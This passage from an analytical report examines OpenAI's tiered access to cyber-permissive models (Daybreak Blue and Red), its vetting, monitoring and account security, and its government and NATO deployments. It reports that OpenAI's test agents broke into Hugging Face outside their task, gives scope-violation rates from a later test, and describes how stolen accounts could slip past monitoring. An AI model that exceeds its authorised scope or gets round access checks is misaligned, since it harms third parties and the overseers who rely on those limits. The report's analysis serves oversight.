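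Simple arithmetic supports his point about numbers, but it also shows the limits of a short list. Suppose each organisation with access has an independent 1% chance each year of letting in an outsider. The figure is invented, and real organisations differ widely. With *n* organisations, the probability of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 40% for 50 organisations, 87% for 200, and very nearly 100% for 1,000. A company with 1,000 members should expect about ten leaks a year, but even with 50 it could not count on keeping outsiders away from the model for long.

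So a company with a sizeable list has to plan for leaks, and the harm depends on how soon it notices and what the intruder can do in the meantime. If the model runs on the developer's own systems, the developer can cut the intruder off, which it can't do with a stolen copy. In the Mythos case, the group reportedly still had access two weeks after it got in. That is worrying for controlled acceleration, which depends on spotting misuse among many more users. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's post show that access to AI models has a market value, so some people will want to sell it. The officials did not identify the models on sale, and there is no sign that the resellers were offering TAC accounts.

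Anthropic's later use of finished outputs reduces the damage from a leak in another way. An intruder who breaks into a scanning tool gets its findings about one customer's code. Those findings could still help an attack on that customer, but the intruder can't use the model against anyone else.

### Which defenders gain from a head start

If attackers will soon have strong models anyway, a few of the best defenders could use the remaining time to work intensively on the most important software, or a great many could each work on their own systems. Which is better depends largely on where the flaws are.

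Some flaws are in software that millions of people use. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which benefits every user who installs the update. In a speech that Martin covered, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month. For software like this, giving access to a small group that includes the right maintainers can get many of the flaws fixed. Having thousands more people search the same code might produce more duplicate reports than repairs.

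Other flaws exist in only one organisation's systems. A hospital may have connected an old server to the internet by mistake, or a city may run billing software that a local contractor wrote years ago. Neither Mozilla nor Microsoft can fix these. Even a patch for shared software protects a machine only once somebody installs it. CSIS makes a similar distinction between patches that everyone can use and vulnerabilities that need a fix made for one system. The attacks that the NCSC described in November mostly exploited problems the victims could have fixed themselves, such as known flaws they had not patched, so a head start for fifty large companies would not have helped them much.

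The spread of these skills is therefore a good reason for wide access to AI help with security in general, but a weaker one for wide access to cyber-permissive models. An organisation can find its unpatched servers with an ordinary model or a conventional scanner, just as attackers do. Maintainers of important software, security researchers, and firms that test the defences of many clients most need permissive models, because they look for unknown flaws or have to prove that an exploit works. This group is much larger than Project Glasswing's initial membership, but far smaller than the group that needs better security.

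Anthropic's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users would need the most advanced tools implies a wider group, and may turn out to be right. Once cheap open models can find unknown flaws as well as Mythos Preview did in April, a small organisation's custom software will no longer be safe just because no skilled attacker has examined it. Many more defenders would then have a use for a permissive model. On Anthropic's timetable, models of that strength could become common between December 2026 and June 2027, so there may be little time to prepare.

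### How the press and experts received the plan

Gold's report for CNN mainly describes OpenAI's position. She broke the news through an interview with Baker and presented the plan as a sharp contrast with Anthropic. She connects this contrast to a wider industry split between companies that want to innovate as fast as possible and those that move more cautiously for fear of social harm. She gives Anthropic's view that a slower approach is needed to restrain an arms race with hackers, but quotes no outside expert on which company is right. She writes that OpenAI wants to throw the doors wide open, which is stronger than anything in the roadmap, since every government user would still have to pass OpenAI's checks.

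Baker said in that interview that OpenAI did not think it should be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". The roadmap goes only a little way towards sharing that decision. Governments can help to identify the missions and sectors where the models would do the most good, but OpenAI runs the vetting, sets the levels of access and decides when to withdraw it. The company proposes no outside body to share those decisions or to hear appeals from people it turns down. Although Anthropic controls access more tightly, it had come closer to Baker's idea in April, when it suggested that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects like its own. The export controls in June showed that a government can take part of the decision away from a company.

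Infosecurity Magazine also mostly relays the plan, listing who would gain access and what OpenAI wanted from governments. But under a subheading about OpenAI seeking closer government ties, it sets the plan beside Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration, which implies that OpenAI saw an opening. This is plausible, since federal agencies were moving away from Claude and needed other suppliers. However, the magazine quotes nobody who says the dispute influenced the plan, and OpenAI had launched TAC in February, before the Pentagon's March designation. The dispute may therefore explain the plan's emphasis on government better than it explains TAC itself.

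TechInformed goes furthest in assessing the document. It treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches, which CNN contrasted, as two versions of the same policy. It considers Anthropic's scheme more restrictive, but argues that both companies are converging on what it calls gated distribution, in which the developer decides who may use a powerful model and on what terms. Simon Willison had reached a similar view two weeks earlier, when he compared TAC with Glasswing. Anthropic's three-level programme has since confirmed their view.

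TechInformed also notes that an organisation joining TAC would have to prove its identity, sign legal statements, meet security standards, report abuse and accept monitoring, and that OpenAI could reduce or remove its access. It compares these terms to the controls companies place on their most trusted administrators, and advises security and legal teams not to treat TAC like an ordinary software subscription. It adds that relying on intermediaries to reach small operators passes some of the oversight risk to those intermediaries.

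Of the three articles, only TechInformed's weighs the roadmap's consequences in any detail, and none includes an independent expert's judgement of it. Specialists have said more about the surrounding questions, and their views help a reader judge the case for wide access. CSIS supports trusted access as one part of a national strategy, but its executive summary does not discuss the roadmap. Chismon's argument about attackers and defenders bears directly on OpenAI's reasoning, although Martin's account of it does not mention the roadmap.

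### The question of commercial motive

OpenAI sells access to its models, so its plan to put them into every level of government and thousands of companies is also a way to find customers. TechInformed comes close to saying this when it observes that OpenAI had begun turning its access model into a product programme. None of the three articles accuses the company of disguising a sales strategy as public policy or puts that charge to it.

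The closest thing to a reply is Baker's comment to Gold about not reserving cyber defence for the largest companies, though she was explaining the policy rather than answering a critic. The comment does not settle much, because a company that wants more customers would also want to reach smaller ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar charge in the week before the roadmap came out, when he called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Lindner was also unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was hype, though he had no doubt that defenders now had less time to react. The accusation has some logic, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds like one worth paying for, and Anthropic has since offered Mythos-powered scans to business customers. But separate tests by AISI found that the model was a real improvement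 on its predecessors, so marketing cannot be the whole explanation.

Both companies can therefore make money from their preferred policy, OpenAI by signing up many defenders early and Anthropic by making its best model scarce. This is a reason to check each company's claims, but it does not help much in choosing between the policies.

The companies' power over other businesses may matter more than their sales. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. An AI company that admits one security firm and turns down another can affect which one wins customers, whatever its reasons. Wider access reduces this problem by leaving out fewer firms, but the developer still decides who gets the most permissive level. Published admission rules are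 therefore useful to both OpenAI's business customers and anyone checking its promises.

OpenAI's motive would be easier to judge from how it treats defenders who bring in little money. A large bank can pay for its own use and may buy other products later, while a rural water utility may need free access and a lot of technical help and is unlikely to become an important customer. OpenAI's September pledge of $1 billion for essential services is some evidence that it will spend money on such organisations, although credits for its own models cost the company less than their face value and may bring in future customers.

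## How access is granted, monitored and withdrawn

The case for wide access depends on vetting and monitoring, which the roadmap covers mainly in its fourth pillar. OpenAI says there that access to permissive models should depend on who the user is, what they want to do, how well they protect their own systems and how much their work helps defend others. Since April the company has built access levels on this principle and changed them several times.

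### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on May 7, eight days after the roadmap, sets out three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Approved TAC members got the same model with classifiers that blocked fewer security requests. A limited group of people who defend critical infrastructure could also try a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI intended this model to accept more security requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at security work, and advised most teams to start with GPT-5.5.

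OpenAI also launched Daybreak in May. The programme combines OpenAI's models with Codex, Codex Security and partner companies' tools, according to the company's *Daybreak* page. TAC became the part of Daybreak through which OpenAI decides who gets relaxed safeguards.

By June, the most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was also becoming more capable. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reported that an updated version reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark, up from 81.8% for the preview. Only about 30 partners could use it.

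OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current names of the access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10. Blue relaxes the safeguards around general models, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start there. Red adds models trained for security research. The first new one was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown flaws and combining them into working attacks. A day later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that both levels were available through Amazon's cloud service.

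OpenAI added a still more restricted level of access on November 5, when it released GPT-6 Cyber to a chosen group of Red customers. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that OpenAI rates this model Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, whereas it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer at the same time, and said the remaining Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

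At the end of November OpenAI listed the levels in its help pages as follows:

| Level | Who can apply | General models with fewer refusals | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | None |
| Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None |
| Red | Organisations | The Blue models, plus GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
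| Red with extra approval | Red organisations | The same as Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber |

Some customers also still use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI will withdraw from its programming interface (API) on February 1, 2027.

Blue members can use the newest general models, but mostly with the same safeguards as everybody else. The main exception is for Blue members in an organisation that also has Red approval, who can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models. OpenAI says it is working on relaxing Astra's safeguards for Blue members more generally. The delay is consistent with the roadmap's rule that stronger models need stricter vetting, but fits less well with its aim of getting the best available models to trusted defenders quickly, because most of those defenders are supposed to start at Blue.

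### What an applicant has to do

An individual can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. Before verifying their identity, the applicant must turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, and register two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present. The applicant then verifies their identity, chooses which key to use for Daybreak and waits for a decision. This process requires much more than the photo ID check OpenAI used in April.

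Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. If the check fails, the applicant may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation submits a form, and the identity-checking company Persona emails the organisation's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then does its own checks and decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Approval for Blue does not imply approval for Red, and buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee either.

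In its application, the organisation may also have to describe its security skills, the defensive work it wants the models for and the workspace it will use. OpenAI weighs these answers alongside the applicant's identity, the risks and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. These criteria follow the roadmap closely.

The roadmap also calls for legal attestations, which are formal statements that bind the user. In August OpenAI listed them among its controls, and members must agree to its Cyber Abuse Policy. The policy bars them from compromising other people's systems, and from doing dual-use work with malicious intent or beyond what the system's owner has allowed. Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. But the onboarding guide does not include a step for customers to prove that they have permission to test a particular target,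 so the agreement gives OpenAI grounds to act against a dishonest customer but does little to identify one in advance.

Security requirements rise with the level of access. Organisations with Red access must use single sign-on, which lets them manage their staff's logins in one place. By default, their API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from network addresses OpenAI has approved in advance. The roadmap also requires members to report abuse, but the guides for applicants do not explain what to report or to whom.

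After approval, the ordinary safeguards stay in place until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or a particular project. Staff who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. These steps reduce the amount of everyday work that runs with relaxed safeguards. They offer less protection against an intruder, who can switch Daybreak on once inside an authorised account.

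### One request at several levels

OpenAI's August announcement shows how four versions of its models responded to the same request for a complete program that would get around a computer's protection for stored secrets and read data saved by a web browser. Both a thief and someone testing a company's defences might need such a program. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to the request. The public GPT-5.6 Sol refused, as did the same model with Blue access and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for specialists.

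The request did not say who owned the computer or whether the owner had agreed to a test, so OpenAI relied on what it already knew about the customer. An error in vetting therefore matters much more at Red than at Blue.

A less extreme example from May shows what the middle level is for. A user asked for a demonstration of a published vulnerability, which a defender might use to check that a repair had worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to find affected software. With TAC, the same model built the demonstration and tested it locally, but refused to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do so.

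OpenAI now suggests that organisations use the May request about the published flaw to check that their access works. It adds that the request may not succeed, since some higher-risk requests may still fail after approval.

To measure the difference between levels more broadly, OpenAI created a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It counts how often a model responds to advanced requests, such as ones to get past a login, gain more control over a machine or link several flaws into one attack. The results, all from August, were:

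| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself is still trained to refuse very risky ones. Removing the filters raised completion on this test by only half a percentage point, so the model's training must account for nearly all the refusals. OpenAI had to train a different model to change that behavior.

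OpenAI chose the requests from the most dangerous end of security work, so Blue's score of 2% does not mean that it refuses 98% of what defenders ask. Reviewing code, sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware and checking patches mostly fall outside that range. For example, a programmer checking a login page for flaws does not usually need a complete attack on it.

Blue may be the better choice for some of this work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on another OpenAI test, in which a model had to search a codebase, find serious flaws and write a useful report. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on a difficult exploit-building test with a standard limit on the number of steps, although GPT-5.6-Cyber came closer when OpenAI doubled the limit. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on an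 easier exploit-building test and at finding new flaws and judging their severity.

OpenAI's announcement also does not compare how often the public model and Blue refuse routine defensive requests, the figure that would matter most to an ordinary defender. Without it, nobody can tell from the announcement how much trouble Blue saves. The test does not show whether an answer was correct or whether the person asking had a legitimate purpose. A 95% completion rate helps penetration testers, whose job is to break into systems with permission, but it would help an attacker who had passed the checks just as much.

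### Monitoring and the steps afterwards

The roadmap describes two kinds of monitoring. One runs during a request and can stop it. The other later reviews records of what users did and compares suspicious activity with outside intelligence about known attackers and stolen accounts. OpenAI says the results help it decide when to act against a user, warn a partner or change its safeguards.

OpenAI has documented the immediate checks better than the later ones. Its help pages say that an approved user may find a request blocked, slowed or sent to another model, and that some safeguards apply even at Red. In August the company promised better monitoring within weeks, without saying what would change.

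The model also needs monitoring, because a vetted customer with honest intentions can still run an agent that attacks something outside the agreed test. In July, agents in OpenAI's test systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete an assigned task. OpenAI now encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on automatic review, which checks actions that need special permission and can block destructive ones. It also advises them to isolate security work from live systems and the open internet.

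OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents staying within the authorised scope as one of the new model's main improvements. Riley describes a test, modelled on a real failure, in which OpenAI gave models a hard task and surrounded it with other services that were easy to break into but off limits. Without any special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its scope in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber once it added the instructions. But the July incident also happened in a setting that OpenAI controlled, and customers' networks will present opportunities to exceed the scope that the test did not include.

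When monitoring finds a problem, the roadmap gives OpenAI a range of responses. The company has documented some of them much better than others:

| Response named in the roadmap | What OpenAI has documented since |
|---|---|
| Block more requests | Filters can block, slow or redirect requests from approved users |
| Add friction to an account | Users may see a message that OpenAI has temporarily limited their access |
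| Lower quotas | The help pages mention usage limits, but not as a response to misuse |
| Require a new login | Individuals who lose access over account security must verify their identity again |
| Move a user to a lower level | A single request may go to a fallback model, but OpenAI describes no case of a customer moving from Red to Blue |
| Remove access | Individuals can lose approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a suitable key |

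The best-documented reason for removal is a lapse in the user's own security, which OpenAI can check automatically. Correcting the problem does not automatically restore access, and the user may have to go through another review. OpenAI's help pages also mention notices about other policy decisions, presumably including decisions about misuse, but do not describe how the company investigates such cases. The pages offer no independent appeal.

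OpenAI has also removed people because of its own mistake. It says it corrected a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the individual Blue accounts affected and apologised. Those users could apply again under the current rules. OpenAI does not describe the fault, but the need to verify people again suggests that some had joined without completing a proper check. The episode shows that OpenAI can withdraw access from a group of users, one of the powers the roadmap calls for, but not that it can spot an approved user who has started to misuse a model.

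As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published how many approved users it has banned or moved to a lower level, or how often these users misuse its models. It also has not said how many accounts the verification fault affected. The completion-rate test is the closest thing to a public measure of refusals, but it uses requests that OpenAI selected and does not measure refusals in customers' daily use.

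A count of bans would be hard to interpret on its own, because a low number could mean either that OpenAI screens applicants carefully or that it misses abuse. OpenAI could make the count more useful by hiring testers to apply under false pretences, or to behave suspiciously after approval, and publishing how many it caught and how quickly. It could do this without revealing how its defences work.

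### Friction, privacy and stolen accounts

Defenders had good reason to want fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish this customer's comment, so it is not a typical result, but it shows how much a refusal can delay a specialist's work.

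The new access levels move much of the inconvenience from individual requests to the application process. A large company can assign someone to complete the business check, set up logins and manage permissions. These steps take up more of a small organisation's time, and some small organisations may give up before they get access to the model.

Independent researchers have a more serious problem. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals and organisations could use Red, but by late November individuals could no longer apply, although a few may have access as exceptions. These researchers have some of the best reasons to use a permissive model, since they look for unknown flaws and often have to prove that a flaw is real. A researcher with a long public record of responsible work may be a safer user than an employee at a company OpenAI barely knows, although an organisation gives OpenAI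 more to check and an administrator to contact when something goes wrong.

The rules may also be unclear to consultants hired to test a client's network. OpenAI lets members test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, which is the usual arrangement in penetration testing. But it limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes security services for outside customers. It has a separate partner programme for those services.

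Monitoring is also difficult, because requests about security can be very sensitive. A hospital that asks a model to examine its systems may reveal flaws it has not yet fixed, and a record of the conversation would be valuable to an attacker. Some customers therefore have agreements, known as zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. But without records, OpenAI cannot look back through weeks of activity for a pattern that no single request would show.

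In April OpenAI responded to this conflict by warning that such customers might face restrictions. It now makes the two decisions separately. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which a customer has to arrange for each part of the service. API projects with zero data retention generally also need Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Judging by its name, this checks for misuse while limiting who sees the data, but OpenAI's onboarding guide does not explain how it works. The roadmap promises to preserve privacy "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when monitoring should come first. Customers could better judge that choice if OpenAI stated in its applicant guides how long it keeps the records of approved users and when its staff may read them.

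An attacker who takes over an approved account bypasses vetting, and OpenAI has tightened its account security rules several times. In May it announced that individuals using its most permissive models would need Advanced Account Security from June 1. In August it extended the requirement, so that all individual Daybreak accounts would need physical keys from September 1. Existing members had until October 1.

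Physical security keys are a strong defence against phishing. A fake login page can trick somebody into typing a password or a code from a text message, but a key responds only to the genuine site, and the secret inside it cannot be copied to another device. OpenAI does not accept keys stored on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose. Support staff cannot bypass the login requirements, so an attacker cannot get in by phoning them and posing as a locked-out user. However, a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

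Organisations that use the API also risk having their API key stolen. The key is a string of characters that identifies their software to OpenAI, and a thief can copy it. The approved-network rule for GPT-6 Cyber reduces this risk, since a stolen key alone will not work from an attacker's own computer. OpenAI does not describe the same default for GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though that model completed 95% of the requests in the August test and is now open to every Red organisation.

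None of these measures stops a member who willingly makes requests for somebody else, or malware that takes over a computer after its owner has signed in. Both would look like an approved user working from the right place with the right key. To catch them, OpenAI has to notice a change in the account's activity, for example when an account that normally examines one company's code starts to probe an unrelated network.

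## Access for governments in the United States and allied countries

In April 2026, OpenAI vetted government agencies that wanted its cyber-permissive model in the same way as companies, a source told Axios. By September, it was promising to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the filters around its general models. That promise came about four and a half months after OpenAI said it would widen government access "in the coming days".

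### The months after the promise

OpenAI had federal officials' attention in April. Baker told Gold that people from the Pentagon, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and DARPA, the military's research agency, had tried the company's latest model at a workshop in Washington. Many agencies run old systems that are hard to secure and patch, and Axios noted that the new models could help them find severe flaws faster.

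OpenAI vets governments like businesses, so an official title alone doesn't get anyone access. This probably favours agencies that already have strong security teams. The roadmap covers national security agencies, county health departments and offices that pay benefits, but a national security agency can describe its skills on the application form more easily than the others.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many American agencies joined TAC between May and August. Over the summer, it said more about allied countries and about what it would not let governments do.

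### Limits on national security work

On July 8 OpenAI published its National Security Principles. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was expanding its cyber and biosecurity work with the US and allied governments. The company had held listening sessions with its staff and asked David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgement. The principles cover law enforcement as well as national security, and apply to existing contracts, including OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

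That agreement, reached earlier in the year, allows the military to use OpenAI's models on classified systems. It has three restrictions, which OpenAI says are consistent with the new principles. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions automatically, as in a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

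When OpenAI announced the deal, it said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) asked how that could be, since the government had dropped Anthropic for insisting on two of the same limits. The wording may partly explain it, because the scope of a ban on "mass" surveillance, or on using a model to "direct" a weapon, depends on how the contract defines those words.

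None of the three restrictions covers offensive hacking, which is the more important point for cyber defence. In some governments, one agency both protects the government's own networks and breaks into other people's. Daybreak's permission rules are stricter here, since a foreign government is unlikely to agree to a break-in. But OpenAI did not explain in July how those rules apply to an agency that does both jobs, or whether they extend to the Pentagon's classified systems.

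OpenAI argues that democratic institutions should settle the hardest of these questions, and it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August it launched an initiative, described in its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), to help oversight bodies build the expertise to scrutinise governments' use of AI. Those bodies probably need the help, but OpenAI is an awkward choice to provide it because it sells to the agencies they oversee.

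### The agreement with the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles much of the federal government's purchasing, and its OneGov programme negotiates prices for all agencies at once. On September 10 it announced a new agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published the same day, adds the terms for Daybreak. Together, the two announcements offer governments the following:

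| Term | What OpenAI offers |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | All three branches of the federal government, and state, local and tribal governments |
| Duration | 27 months, from October 1, 2026, to December 31, 2028 |
| Licence fee | None, instead of the usual $15 per user per month |
| Usage | Half price, with no minimum order or spending commitment |
| Daybreak Blue | Approval for every verified government entity, at half the commercial price |
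| Daybreak Red | On request, at the full commercial price |
| How to buy | From OpenAI, through resellers or through supported cloud marketplaces |
| Support | Training, webinars, help with setting up, usage estimates and spending controls |

The offer goes beyond the roadmap, which mentioned only federal, state and local governments. According to OpenAI, about 23 million public employees are eligible. Just over 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under earlier agreements.

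The change to vetting is the most useful part for defenders. A government body now only has to pass verification to get Blue, so a small town no longer has to show that its security work is important enough, as a company still does. Government bodies still have to request Red, and OpenAI can refuse.

GSA's release does not mention Daybreak and presents the agreement as a way to buy ChatGPT. OpenAI describes automatic approval for Blue as its own new policy. Automatic approval, the commitment that matters most to the roadmap, may therefore be a promise by OpenAI rather than a term of its contract with the government.

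Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a post on a small AI news blog, summarises some further terms from GSA's website. They include "most-favored" pricing protections, which normally bar a supplier from offering a better price to comparable customers. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two will assess progress after one year. A one-year review is more than OpenAI promised in the roadmap, but if it treats all ChatGPT usage alike, it will not show how many agencies use the models for security.

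The discount covers versions of ChatGPT authorised under FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies. OpenAI says these versions are suitable for civilian agencies' internal data, and it offers others for more sensitive work. It did not explain in September whether agencies can use Blue in any of them. A federal security team that is not allowed to put its code into the ordinary commercial service would need to know this before applying.

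### What agencies save and what they still pay

For an organisation with 1,000 users, the waived licence fee is worth

1,000 users × $15 a month × 27 months = $405,000.

Usage is charged separately, and OpenAI says each agency places and pays for its own order. The discount applies to "eligible first-party usage", which presumably means using OpenAI's own products rather than another company's security tool that uses an OpenAI model.

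The usage bill depends on how much people use the models. If each of the 1,000 users used $20 worth a month at normal prices, an invented but plausible figure, the organisation would pay $10 per user per month under the agreement, or $270,000 over 27 months. A customer paying full price would owe $540,000 for the same usage plus $405,000 for licences, a total of $945,000.

The saving is different for federal agencies, which were not paying $15 a month before. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports, citing a GSA spokesperson, that ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user per year, or $191,000 for 1,000 users. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have it for a year for $1, however many people used it. OpenAI also included 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models.

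| Period | Licences for a federal agency with 1,000 users | Usage |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | $191,000 a year | No separate charge reported |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | $1 for the year | Unlimited use of advanced models for 60 days |
| October 2026 to December 2028 | Nothing | Half price, paid by the agency |

The agency therefore pays $1 less for licences than it did the year before, but it starts paying for usage. The $405,000 figure is a better guide for a state or city, which could not use the $1 offer and might otherwise have paid the standard fee.

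GSA's Laura Stanton said that the first round of cheap deals let agencies try the technology before committing to a long purchasing process, and that paying by consumption was the logical next step. That is reasonable for an agency that can predict its use, but security teams may find this harder because a model may need many attempts to find a flaw, each using tokens. An agency with a fixed budget may have to stop a search early. Teams that need Red for work such as proving that an exploit is real get no discount.

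### Allied governments

The roadmap promised allies access only "over time", but OpenAI started early. In the week of April 21, it began briefing the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership, to get them vetted and signed up.

In its July statement, OpenAI listed eight countries with which it had set up TAC partnerships in the previous month. This partly supplied the list of governments that Infosecurity Magazine had found missing from the roadmap. On November 17, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* and press reports based on it gave more details.

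| Country or body | Access OpenAI has announced | Use or results made public |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada | Briefings in April, TAC partnerships by July | None |
| United Kingdom | Briefings in April, a partnership on cyber, testing and evaluation by July | Its AI Security Institute received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate |
| New Zealand | Briefings in April | None |
| Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands | TAC partnerships by July | None |
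| France, Germany | TAC partnerships by July, access for national agencies by November | None |
| Poland | TAC partnership by July, access for national agencies by November | Six flaws found in network equipment |
| European Union | TAC partnership by July | Four flaws found in software used by EU institutions |
| Ukraine | Daybreak access by November | Its digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure |
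| NATO | Access for its core institutions by November | Up to 300 billion tokens a month, and a training exercise |

The July list does not include New Zealand, although OpenAI may have reached an agreement with the country later or without announcing it. OpenAI also did not explain what a TAC partnership includes, so the term could mean that dozens of analysts use a model every day or only that one agency has signed an agreement.

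Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use. Fixes are available for all four. ENISA also worked with CERT-EU, the team that handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, to review 27 software projects with models from several companies. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential problems found in the review and confirmed that 95% (about 84) were real.

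That rate is impressive, given how many poor AI-written reports maintainers have complained about. But an agency cannot use it to choose a supplier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that the figure combines all the models and that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own. The figure also covers only the problems that maintainers had assessed.

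CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the search, tested the findings on real systems and reported them to MikroTik. After MikroTik released fixes, CERT Polska confirmed that they blocked the attacks it had seen. It is hard to tell how much the models contributed, because the researchers were specialists who did much of the work themselves.

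### NATO's use of Daybreak

NATO's Communications and Information Agency provides OpenAI's cybersecurity models to the alliance's core institutions. NATO has used up to 300 billion input and output tokens combined in a month, the largest figure in the November announcement.

This figure is good evidence that NATO is doing more than trying the models out, but it is little help in judging how much NATO has benefited. It is a peak rather than an average, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not say which period it covers. An agent that reads the same program a hundred times uses a hundred times as many tokens as one that reads it once, whether or not it finds anything. OpenAI has not given a matching count of flaws that NATO found or fixed.

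Usage on this scale is also expensive. At 300 billion tokens a month, every dollar a supplier charges per million tokens adds $300,000 to the monthly bill. Dylan Browne, the agency's general manager, said that wider use would help NATO understand its token consumption, reduce its costs and evaluate competing products. His mention of competing products suggests that NATO has not committed to OpenAI permanently.

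In November the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia, also used Daybreak in its Crossed Swords exercise. Participants built, tested and worked alongside AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping people in charge. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI helped.

OpenAI presents the exercise as part of its support for defenders, but Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes it as training in offensive operations. Both can be right. Defenders learn a lot by attacking a practice network, and the organisers presumably agreed to the attacks, so the exercise would be within Daybreak's rules. But participants can also use these skills in real operations, and OpenAI's checks on its own platform would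 not reveal what they later do with other tools.

### Eligibility and use

By September, OpenAI had clearly made American government bodies eligible for Blue. Any that pass verification can get it at half price, with training, including courts, legislatures and tribal governments, which OpenAI had not mentioned in April. If eligibility alone counts as delivery, the company can even cite Gold's April report to argue that it met its original deadline.

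Evidence that American governments use the models for cyber defence is much thinner. In its September announcement, OpenAI says that Daybreak is improving government defenders' research into vulnerabilities, their analysis of malware and their development of security tools. It does not name any of these defenders or give a figure. The agencies it does name used its products for other work:

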